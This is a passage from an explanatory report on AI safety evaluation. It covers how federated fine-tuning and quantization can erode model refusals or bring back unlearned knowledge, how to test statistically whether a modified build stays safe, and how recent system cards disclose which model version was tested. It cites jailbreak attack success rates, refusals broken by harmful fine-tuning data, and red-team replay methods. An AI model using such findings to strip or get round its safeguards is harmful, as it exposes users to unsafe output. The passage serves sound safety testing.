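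They also tried training the model to keep its original responses to the same 500 examples, without teaching it new refusals. Mistral then refused only 18.1 percent of the harmless prompts, but attacks still succeeded 46.7 percent of the time, not far below the original 52.1 percent. In Llama, which was much safer to begin with, the same method kept attack success at 4.9 percent, so preserving a model's original behaviour is most useful when that behaviour was already good.

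Safety training before the federated rounds can't reliably replace repair afterward. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 extra safety examples, which reduced attack success to zero, and then trained an adapter on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rose to 24.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the model without the extra safety training. The vendor in the hospital example would do better to repair its assistant after round forty and then test it again. If the hospitals later resume training, the repair may wear off too.

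## Does the order of fine-tuning and quantization matter?

The order matters because rounding can erase a small change to a weight or make it several times larger. A vendor that trains a model and then quantizes it gets a different build from one that quantizes first, even if both use the same data. Rounding is most likely to distort small corrections, such as the safety training a vendor might add after the last federated round.

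### Three pipelines

The simplest pipeline is to fine-tune the model at 16 bits and then quantize it. In the hospital example, the vendor made its first 4-bit build this way.

A vendor can also quantize first and then train an adapter on the 4-bit model. The best-known method is QLoRA. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) explains that the 4-bit weights stay fixed while the software converts them to higher precision for each calculation and adds the 16-bit adapter's contribution. The adapter therefore trains with the rounding errors already in place and can learn to offset some of them. QLoRA suits federated training because clients need less memory to hold the model. The finished build stores the 4-bit weights and the adapter separately.

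In the third pipeline, the vendor merges that adapter into the 4-bit model's weights and quantizes the sum. This produces a single 4-bit file, like build B in the hospital example.

### Updates that vanish or jump

The 4-bit levels in the earlier rounding example include 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Weights between 0.50 and 0.60 round to 0.55, and weights between 0.60 and 0.70 round to 0.65. If training moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.55, so rounding erases the update. If training moves a weight from 0.59 to 0.61, the rounded weight goes from 0.55 to 0.65, so an update of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1.

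The table applies an update of +0.02 to both weights in each pipeline.

| Original weight | Fine-tune, then quantize | Quantize, then add adapter | Merge adapter, quantize again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57 | 0.57 → 0.55 |

The second weight ends up at 0.65, 0.57 or 0.55, depending on the pipeline. In practice the updates would also differ, because the adapter trains on top of different weights.

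Quantizing a model after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase the whole update. If the levels are 0.1 apart and the model's weights are spread evenly between them, an update of 0.02 pushes one weight in five across a rounding boundary. Each of those weights changes by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. The quantized update is coarser, so it may or may not have the same effect on the model's behaviour.

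Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model is riskier because every weight already equals a quantization level. If the second quantization uses the same levels, an update smaller than 0.05 can't move any weight to the next level. A different file format would have different levels, so rounding would preserve some updates and enlarge others.

*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports this kind of loss in practice. Merging adapters into 4-bit models by plain rounding reduced accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. Several merged models scored about the same as they had before the adapter was added. The losses were severe in one 4-bit format and mild in two very large models that used another. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show what happens to refusals.

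Some methods avoid the problem by limiting what the adapter can change. In *QA-LoRA* (2023), the adapter adds the same amount to every weight in a group, so the software can merge it without further rounding by changing the group's stored minimum. For example, raising the minimum from −0.75 to −0.73 moves all 16 levels up by 0.02. *Scale-QLoRA* adjusts only the scale of each block of weights, and its merged models stayed within 0.2 percentage points of their accuracy before merging.

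A vendor can also leave the adapter unmerged. The 40-million-weight adapter that Li and colleagues trained for Llama-2-7B takes up about 80 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is small compared with a 4-gigabyte model.

#### A lost style at 8 bits

Small updates can disappear at 8 bits too. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, to talk in a distinctive style. Training raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale from 0 to 2. Converting the model to a standard 8-bit format reduced the style score to 1.081, while the general ability score rose slightly, from 1.438 to 1.491.

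Choosing the quantization scales to minimise rounding error lowered the style score further, to as low as 0.260, almost back to where it started. One possible reason is that DeepSeek releases this model's weights in an 8-bit format, which Yu and colleagues converted to 16 bits before training. The weights therefore started on 8-bit levels, and the scales with the least error may have been those that returned most weights to those levels.

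The paper's own method chooses scales that preserve the direction of each update, even if the total rounding error is larger. It brought the style score back to 1.718. This was a pilot study with a small training set and no safety tests, but it shows that a model quantized with less rounding error can lose more of what it has just learned.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

The best-documented case of lost updates is machine unlearning, in which developers train a model to remove specified knowledge, such as a copyrighted book or someone's private data. They usually keep the updates very small to avoid damaging the model's other knowledge.

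*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The tests measured how well each model could continue passages word for word and answer questions about them. With the four methods that also tried to protect the model's other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83 percent after 4-bit quantization.

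The table gives the word-for-word scores for one of these methods on the Harry Potter novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Quantization alone did not make a model reproduce the novels, since the model never trained on them still scored low at 4 bits. After quantization, the unlearned model also did better on questions about related material it was meant to retain, which is consistent with rounding having moved it back towards the original. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much knowledge as round-to-nearest.

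The 83 percent figure depends on the baseline. It seems to compare each 4-bit unlearned model with a 4-bit copy of the original, which has lost some knowledge too. Averaging the published word-for-word and question scores on that basis gives 23 percent before quantization and 86 percent after, close to the reported figures. Measured against the original at full precision, the 4-bit unlearned models retained about 62 percent, a smaller but still large recovery.

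Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the updates, which leaves most weights in the original and unlearned models rounding to the same value. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured this in a model with seven billion weights. Unlearning changed the weights by an average of only 0.00003 and left 83 percent of them unchanged. At 4 bits, more than 99.9 percent rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

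That last figure probably overstates the overlap in most real builds, because the quantization levels were set for whole layers or the whole model and were about 0.27 apart. Quantizing in groups of 32 or 64 weights gives much finer levels. The share of unchanged weights also poorly predicts whether unlearning will last, since the overlap was about 99 percent at 8 bits, where the 2024 study found almost no recovery.

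#### Does it happen every time?

Later studies found that the effect depends on what the model has to forget and which unlearning method is used. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect for the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning with one method, the model's score on questions about the novels rose from 2.1 at full precision to 30.3 at 4 bits. They also used this method to remove hazardous knowledge and tested the model with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. The model got 28 percent right at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

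This is encouraging for safety, but the unlearning may have lasted because it was so destructive, since drastic changes are more likely to survive rounding. When Fan and colleagues asked the unlearned model a question from the same test and let it answer freely, it produced gibberish.

A lower score after quantization can be misleading too. With another method, 4-bit rounding cut the Harry Potter question score from 24.4 to 8.2, but the score on related material that the model should have kept also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. The model had become worse at answering questions, so the lower Harry Potter score isn't evidence of better forgetting.

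Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, found little recovery even on the kind of test where the 2024 study found a lot. With ordinary fine-tuning, most memorisation scores stayed level or fell at 4 bits. But some of those runs had removed much less knowledge to begin with, so there was less to recover. One left the word-for-word score at 51, compared with 99.7 in the original model.

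#### Making unlearning last

Larger updates could fix this, but they can damage other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model most involved in the targeted text. For the method in the table above, this cut the 4-bit word-for-word score from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for related knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

Abitante and colleagues concentrated the updates in a LoRA adapter, which they merged into the full-precision weights before quantizing. In their best result, the model scored zero on questions about the novels before and after 4-bit quantization, and it kept more related knowledge than a model unlearned by ordinary fine-tuning. The same method barely worked on the news articles, where the 4-bit model scored 53.7 and a 4-bit copy of the original model scored 55.1.

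The optimizer, the method that updates the weights during training, may also matter. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that unlearning survived quantization much better with a zeroth-order optimizer, which tries small changes to the weights instead of calculating the best direction to change them.

Claims of a fix need checking against the 4-bit results. Mishra and Mehreen say that their remedy preserves forgetting, but across ten settings, the 4-bit scores for reproducing news articles word for word ranged from 24 to 37, compared with 24 without the remedy. The problem also appears in a newer paper, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which finds that 4-bit models generally remember more of what they were meant to forget than 8-bit ones.

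### What this means for safety repairs

Safety training after federated rounds, like unlearning, tries to change one kind of behaviour and leave the rest alone. It can also be brief, with as few as 10 examples in Guo and colleagues' repairs. If the resulting updates are small compared with the gaps between quantization levels, the final quantization could undo part of the repair. It could also enlarge some updates and make the model refuse too much.

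The unlearning studies are only indirect evidence for this, because refusing a request is different from forgetting a book. But they are a good reason to run the safety test after the last quantization. If the hospital vendor repairs its model after round forty, tests it at 16 bits and then quantizes it for the tablets, it will not have tested the version that nurses use.

A vendor can also make the repair during or after quantization, so that later rounding can't remove it. Chen and colleagues' method, described earlier, trains the quantized model. *Q-realign* builds the repair into 8-bit quantization. It finds a boundary between the internal activity that harmful and harmless requests produce in the original, safe model. It then chooses quantization settings that keep the fine-tuned model's activity on harmless requests the same and push its activity on harmful ones further onto the harmful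 side of the boundary.

This reduced the average harmful score from 37.3 to 7.6 percent in Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on data with 0 to 20 percent harmful examples. Accuracy fell by less than one point. The main comparison does not include an ordinary 8-bit build, so it can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from the safety objective.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized

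*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) compared adapter training on the full-precision Llama-2-7B chat model with the same training on a version quantized with GPTQ. The training data combined 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples.

| Training method | Attack success, full precision | Attack success, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA adapter | 89.42% | 83.65% |
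| Adapter with SafeLoRA | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Adapter with SPLoRA | 0.38% | 0% |

Both models were very unsafe after fine-tuning, though the quantized one was slightly safer, by 5.8 points. This is weak evidence that quantization helped, because results can vary between repeated training runs, by up to 9 points in Fraser and colleagues' study. Le also gives no results for either model before fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much safety each one lost.

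The repairs made a far larger difference. SafeLoRA compares a chat model with its base model to find the directions in which safety training moved the weights, then projects the adapter's changes onto those directions. SPLoRA removes or replaces the parts of the adapter that seem unsafe. The percentages are consistent with a test of 520 prompts, in which 0.19 percent would be one harmful answer. Neither repair ruined the summaries. With SafeLoRA, the quantized model's summary score fell from 44.4 to 44.1.

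SafeLoRA worked on the GPTQ build even though its safety directions came from full-precision models. But the hospital vendor merges the adapter and quantizes the model again, and the study did not test whether the repair still works after those steps.

### Federated rounds and quantization together

No published study appears to measure the effects of federated rounds and quantization on safety both separately and together. Li and colleagues come closest, since they quantized all their base models to 4 bits during federated training. Their results include the effects of both, but don't show how much quantization contributed or what quantizing the models again would do.

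To separate the effects, researchers would need to run the same safety test on the original model, a quantized build, a federated build and a build with both changes. Suppose attack success is 2 percent in the original, 4 percent after quantization alone and 10 percent after federated training alone. If the effects added up, the build with both changes would have a rate of 12 percent. A measured rate of 20 percent would mean that the combination added 8 percentage points beyond the separate effects, and a rate of 8 percent would mean that one change had partly cancelled the effect of the other.

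The experiment would also have to cover each pipeline, because the order of the steps changes the final weights. Without that experiment, a vendor can't estimate build B's safety by adding a published figure for quantization to one for federated training.

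## What comparison would show that a test result still holds?

To show that a safety result still holds, a vendor has to run the same test on the original and modified models and show that the difference is smaller than a margin set beforehand. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small test can miss a large change.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the two builds were equally safe. Suppose a vendor tries ten harmful prompts on both builds, and the new build answers three that the original refused. Even this difference is not significant (*p* = 0.25), because three changes in the same direction could easily happen by chance.

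Larger tests can be inconclusive too. Kaya found a 3.8-point rise in compliance in the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B. The rise was not significant after correction, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.2 to 7.5 points, so the true rise could have been above 7.

Medical researchers have often mistaken the lack of a significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports on whether treatments were equivalent. In 67 percent of them, the researchers claimed equivalence on that basis. Only 23 percent used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

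Claims about quantized models are no better supported. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original. None had a margin set in advance or came with the item-by-item results needed to check the claim.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two builds is too small to matter. No test can show that they are exactly equal, since that would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* points out. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will count as no material change. They then check whether the data rule out a change in the new build's rate, up or down, of at least that margin.

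Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give a simple way to do both at once. If the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, the builds are equivalent at the usual 5 percent error level. (The interval is 90 percent because each side has its own 5 percent test.) With a margin of 5 points:

| 90% interval for the change in harmful answers | Conclusion |
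|---|---|
| −2 to +3 points | Equivalent |
| +1 to +4 points | A real increase, but within the margin |
| −1 to +8 points | Undecided |
| +6 to +12 points | Materially worse |

A vendor that cares only about increases in harmful answers can run a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. The two-sided test is usually more informative, because a large fall may mean that the build has also started refusing harmless requests.

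There is no standard margin for safety. Tomek and colleagues say the choice depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result. If a hospital's assistant receives 2,000 risky requests a year, a margin of one percentage point allows 20 more harmful answers a year. That might be acceptable for rude replies but not for leaked patient records. A margin in percentage points can also be too lenient for rare, serious harms. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is within a one-point margin but means nine times as many failures, so the hospital should also set a maximum rate for such harms.

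### Running the comparison

1. Fix the prompts, the margins and the scoring rules before looking at any results from the new build.
2. Test the exact file that users will receive, on the software that will run it. Singh found that drawing a different sample of calibration text was enough to reverse whether AWQ or GPTQ scored higher in five of eight comparisons.
3. Give both builds the same system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), filters, sampling settings and reply limit. A second run without the filters shows whether the model itself has changed.
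4. Score both sets of replies in the same way. In one of Singh's experiments, a model's mathematics score went from 23 to 57 percent when only the rule for extracting its answers changed.
5. Pair the labels prompt by prompt, and count the changes in each direction.
6. Calculate the difference and its interval, and report them along with the churn.
7. Run the original a second time, and test a near-lossless build such as an 8-bit one, to see how much the labels change when little else does.

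The software in step 2 can affect the result more than the rounding does. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B scored 18 percent on a set of capability tests, compared with 57 percent for the original. They suspected a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same file in another program.

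Their study also provides a baseline for step 7. Rerunning the same model, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed 1.3 to 2.8 percent of its scores, with no significant loss of accuracy. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed a larger share of safety labels, again with no significant shift. If a near-lossless build shifts by more than the margin, the vendor should check the test before attributing the shift to the new build.

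#### A worked example

The fall in compliance that Kaya found in the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B shows how the calculation works. The 400 jailbreak prompts divide as follows:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

Only the 67 prompts with different labels affect the comparison. Let *b* be the number that changed one way, *c* the number that changed the other way and *n* the total number of prompts:

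- shift = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (54 − 13) / 400 = 10.25 points
- standard error = √[((*b* + *c*) / *n* − shift²) / *n*] = √[(0.1675 − 0.0105) / 400] = 1.98 points

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points, on either side of the shift, so the compliance rate fell by between 6.4 and 14.1 points. Even a 6.4-point drop exceeds 5 points, so the build fails a 5-point equivalence test, although it does so by complying less often.

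If the vendor kept only the two overall rates, 45 and 34.75 percent, it would have to treat them as independent samples, and the interval around the difference between them would be plus or minus 6.7 points. Pairing the results by prompt removes much of the noise because both builds are tested on the same easy and hard prompts.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose 10 percent of labels change after the model is modified, evenly in both directions. With 400 prompts, that is 20 changes each way, so the estimated shift is zero. The standard error is √(0.10 / 400) = 1.58 points, and the 90 percent interval extends 2.6 points either side of zero, which establishes equivalence within 5 points. With only 100 prompts and five changes each way, the interval extends 5.2 points either side, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 5 points.

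A real test would rarely come out at exactly zero, so the vendor needs some room for luck. Singh gives a formula for the number of prompts that should let an unchanged build pass 80 percent of the time. For 10 percent churn and a 5-point margin, it gives 248. But an unchanged build can fail by chance on either side, and with 248 prompts it would pass only about 60 percent of the time. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a stricter formula that allows for both sides, which raises the requirement to 343:

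| Churn | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 | 1,071 | 4,282 |
| 10% | 343 | 2,141 | 8,564 |
| 20% | 686 | 4,282 | 17,128 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts, and doubling the churn requires twice as many. These figures assume that the prompts are independent and that the true shift is zero. A real shift, or a prompt set made up largely of variations on a few templates, would require more prompts.

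Most published comparisons are too small to show whether a test result still holds. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals on capability tests. In the newer group, 17 percent were precise enough to show that the two models' scores were within 2 points of each other, and 6 percent showed a significant difference. Most of the rest could support neither conclusion. In 128 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had the same overall score but got different questions right.

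Low churn can be reassuring on its own, because a rate can never move by more than the churn. If 8 of 400 labels change, the true churn is probably below 3.6 percent, so the harmful-answer rate has probably moved by less than that too. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact to save human labelling by checking only the inputs on which two models give different outputs. The method works well for models that choose from a list of categories, but its guarantees do not cover open-ended text scored by a judge. It would also save little labelling for chatbots, because two builds rarely write identical replies.

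#### When neither build fails

If a harm is rare, the vendor may see no harmful answers from either build, even in 300 independent trials of each. The standard error formula then gives zero, which wrongly implies no uncertainty. A build with a true failure rate of 1 percent would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9 percent chance of showing no failures.

The new build's true rate could therefore be close to 1 percent. If the original's rate is 0.1 percent, the new build could be nearly ten times worse and still have a clean record. The vendor can say that both rates are probably below 1 percent, but not that they are the same.

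### Errors by automatic judges

Large tests usually rely on an AI judge, which makes mistakes. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers but also flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If 2 percent of the original model's answers are harmful, the judge will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7 percent of its answers. If 4 percent of the new build's answers are harmful, the judge will flag 8.4 percent. The measured difference is 1.7 points, close to the true difference of 2 points.

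The error can be much worse if the judge wrongly flags harmless answers at different rates for the two builds. Suppose it flags only 3 percent of the new build's harmless answers, perhaps because they are shorter. It would then flag 6.5 percent of all the new build's answers, which would make the new build look slightly safer than the old one even though it is twice as harmful.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for a judge's errors. People label a sample of the answers, and the tester uses their labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong:

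true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the first case, the formula gives (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 4 percent for the new build, which is correct. But if the tester applies the original's error rates to the new build in the second case, the formula gives 1.7 percent, which still makes the new build look safer than the original.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. When two models answered biology questions, the judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better one look worse with high confidence. The risk is probably smaller for two builds of one model, which are more alike than the two models Fiedler compared. But a quantized build may give rambling or repetitive answers that a judge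 marks less accurately, so people should check a sample of answers from each build.

Kaya checked the judge efficiently by labelling, for each model, every pair of replies that the judge had scored differently and 50 random pairs that it had scored the same. In the forced-start test, Llama-3.2-3B was equivalent to its original within 5 points by the judge's scores, with a 90 percent interval of 3 points either side. The human labels widened the interval to between −9.1 and +10.7 points, which left the result undecided.

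### Several answers to each prompt

A tester who follows Prasad and Pal's advice to collect several answers to each prompt should average the labels for each prompt before comparing the builds. If the original build gives a harmful answer in one of ten tries and the new build in three of ten, the difference for that prompt is 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Ten answers to each of 400 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 4,000 different prompts.

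Some tests instead count a prompt as broken if the judge flags any of its answers, so each additional answer raises the chance of a false failure. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, a safe build that answers each prompt 50 times would appear to fail on 39 percent of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for judge errors greatly lowered the success rates of several attacks, and recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

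### Over-refusal, languages and long answers

Over-refusal needs its own test and margin, using harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous. Each important language also needs its own result. If harmful answers rise by 10 percentage points in only one of ten equally tested languages, the average rises by one point, and the build could still pass a test with a 2-point margin. But requiring a build to pass every test makes false failures more common. If an unchanged build has an 80 percent chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 41 percent chance of passing them all. The vendor may need to use more prompts in each test, or set strict margins only for the languages and harms that matter most.

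The limit on reply length must be high enough for harmful content to appear. When Kaya tripled the limit on 150 of the forced-start prompts, the rise in Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies grew from 4 to 6 points. Yes-or-no labels can also miss an increase in severity. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made one Mistral model's hateful replies more toxic on average, even among replies that fulfilled the request. Counting only fulfilled requests would miss this, so testers should also read some answers from both builds that received the same label.

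### Repeating the red team's work

A benchmark runs the same prompts on the original and modified models, whereas a human attacker changes tactics after each answer. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes people trying to make GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, break its instructions. About 1.5 percent of attempts worked, but the attackers made about 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36 percent of tasks. Testing with one attempt per task would have made the model look much safer.

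*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping past failures in a fixed test suite and running it whenever the model, its instructions or its document collection changes. An attack that rarely works needs many replays to detect. If an attack works 5 percent of the time, 20 replays have a 36 percent chance of missing it, and it takes 59 replays to bring that chance below 5 percent.

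The red team should also spend some time trying new attacks on the new build. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to choose the next test, found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts on every model where the researchers compared the two.

Comparing builds fairly is harder with fresh attacks than with a benchmark, because the results depend on the testers' skill and persistence. The vendor can give testers equal time with each build, without telling them which is which. If testers choose each attack after seeing earlier results, ordinary significance tests may not be valid. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a method that controls the rate of false alarms even when testers decide as they go which attacks to try and when to stop.

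### How often to test during federated training

Suppose the hospital vendor tests its shared model after each of 20 federated rounds, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and the model never gets worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Reusing the same prompts would probably lower that figure, but not to 5 percent. Repeating an equivalence test has the opposite problem, because each new test gives an unsafe build another chance to pass by luck.

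The vendor could allow each test only a 0.25 percent chance of a false alarm, which keeps the total below 5 percent. But each test would then need about twice as many prompts to detect the same change. The vendor could also test less often. The table compares three schedules. In all three, releases follow rounds 10 and 20, and a full test uses 2,141 prompts, enough for a 2-point margin at 10 percent churn.

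| Schedule | Replies to score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every round | 42,820 | Expensive, with many chances for error |
| Full test of the two release candidates | 4,282 | Shows damage late, and not when it began |
| 200-prompt screen every round, full test before release | 8,282, plus 2,141 per alarm | The screen misses small changes |

The third schedule seems best for most vendors. A 200-prompt screen would detect a 10-point rise in harmful answers, with 15 percent churn, about 98 percent of the time. It would detect a 2-point rise only about 23 percent of the time, so passing the screen is no reason to skip the full test. A false alarm only leads to an extra full test.

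A screen is more sensitive if it uses borderline prompts, where the model's result varies from run to run. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a large benchmark and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept at least 85 percent of the questions whose scores changed in two quantized versions. A screen for a model trained further by federated learning should also include some openly harmful requests that the original model consistently refused, because further training can break those refusals.

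#### Which version to compare with

Testing each release only against the previous one can let safety slip. If every release is half a point worse than the last, each could pass a test that allows a one-point drop, yet after 20 releases the model would be 10 points worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In their simulation of gradually worsening updates, bio-creep occurred consistently when each update had to match only the last approved version. Requiring updates to match all previously approved versions controlled it.

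The hospital vendor should therefore compare each new release with build A, the version the red team tested, as well as with the current release. The comparison with the current release shows whether the new one has lost any improvements made since build A.

The vendor also needs some new prompts for each full test. If it keeps choosing checkpoints by their scores on the same prompts, it may end up with a model that does well only on those prompts. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent prompt set and a new one.

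#### When to roll back

The vendor should save a checkpoint after every round and decide in advance what to do for each possible result. It can release a candidate that passes but should not release one that fails. If the result is undecided, the vendor can test more prompts or keep the current version. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for programs that rewrite themselves, keeping the current program when a round is undecided.

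Adding prompts until an ordinary statistical test passes would raise the error rate. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method that stays valid however early it stops and applies one error limit to all rounds combined. In six recorded runs, it needed an average of 19 percent of the possible scores and made no wrong decisions. They tested it on ordinary tasks with right-or-wrong scores, so a vendor would still have to account for errors in the judge's scoring before using it for safety tests.

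If round 20 fails after round 10 passed, the vendor can look for the round where the failure began by testing round 15 and then repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes about four tests. This works only if the damage persists once it appears, and in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments it did not always persist. The vendor should run the full test on the quantized file made from whichever checkpoint it returns to, unless that exact file has already passed.

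## Which model version do developers say they tested?

In their September 2026 cards, Anthropic and OpenAI describe in some detail which model they tested, but those passages do not give its numerical precision. A buyer can often match a published safety score to a checkpoint, but not to a specific build of that checkpoint.

A system card (or model card) is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training and tests. A vendor that builds on another developer's model, as in the hospital example, may have no other record of how the original model did in tests.

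### What recent cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the models' final snapshots unless a section states otherwise. One exception is the test of whether the model could run influence campaigns, for which Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user could obtain.

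Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted organisations. Anthropic labels each result with the version it tested. Mythos results tell Fable customers how the weights behave, but the product may behave differently. For example, Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but the safety instructions Anthropic uses on its website improved its answers. A company that writes its own instructions may not get the same improvement.

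The card is also inconsistent about Mythos, which it describes as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and no safeguards in another. A buyer who relies on a Mythos score should ask which safeguards, if any, were active during that test.

OpenAI also ran its main safety tests on the bare model, without system-level safeguards such as the classifiers that screen conversations, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests for users under 18, however, kept the protections for teenagers in place. Scores for the bare model are useful to a buyer who plans to add different filters, but they may make the finished product look less safe than it is.

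The Astra card gives scores for the latest versions of older models, which may not be the versions OpenAI tested at launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the Astra card differs from the one in its own card, the model, the prompts or the grader may have changed. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. Published scores can also change when the model hasn't. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after releasing the card because it had set up the test wrongly.

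The table adds two older OpenAI releases, o1 and gpt-oss. The *Scope of testing* section in the card for o1, a 2024 model, lists two checkpoints. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the outside review of gpt-oss, a pair of 2025 models with downloadable weights.

| Model | Version in the developer's tests | Precision | Outside testers | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
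| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Final snapshots by default | Not given in the sections on evaluations and external testing | Different iterations, with or without harmlessness training | Not described in those sections |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Main safety tests on the model without system-level safeguards | Not given in the section on training | Took part in jailbreak and prompt-injection tests | Known jailbreaks, plus new automated attacks |
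| o1 (December 2024) | Near-final checkpoint and release version | Not given in the section on scope | Near-final checkpoint | Content-safety tests on the release version |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | The released weights | About 4 bits for most weights | Reviewed the method of the worst-case tests | OpenAI also tested versions it had fine-tuned to be dangerous |

A developer may have run a test even where the entry is "not given." Anthropic, for example, may well have tested its models at the precision it serves. But the phrase "final snapshot" fits both a 16-bit checkpoint and an 8-bit build made from it, so readers can't tell which was tested.

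A model's speed doesn't show whether its developer lowered its precision either. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) advertises output up to 30 percent faster than version 5.1's, and an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Lower precision can speed up a model, but so can better hardware or giving each chip fewer requests at a time. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the opening section of the 5.2 card and those of earlier cards, so the new card is probably no clearer about which version Anthropic tested.

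### Old attacks flatter new models

OpenAI tests each new model with jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. This is a sensible way to catch old failures that return but a poor way to compare two versions, because the prompts were chosen because they worked on the older one.

Suppose two models each fail on 50 of the same 1,000 attacks, but only five attacks succeed against both. If a tester keeps only the 50 that succeeded against the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new one will refuse 45. The new model will look far safer, although both fail on 5 percent of the original 1,000.

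OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the Astra card, saying that lower scores for earlier models are expected because the attacks targeted them. Half of the prompts in its fixed sets come from an attacking program that wasn't used in Astra's training. Those prompts help show whether Astra can resist attacks beyond those it trained on, but they don't remove the disadvantage for older models. The hospital vendor would have the same problem if it replayed build A's eleven failures on build B and reported that build B did better.

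### When the tested and released versions differed

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest example of a developer running some safety tests on an earlier version than the one it released. OpenAI gave a near-final checkpoint to outside red teamers and ran its own catastrophic-risk tests on it. It then trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better, and released the result on 5 December 2024. OpenAI ran its content-safety tests on the released version but did not repeat the red teaming or catastrophic-risk tests, because it judged that the earlier results still applied.

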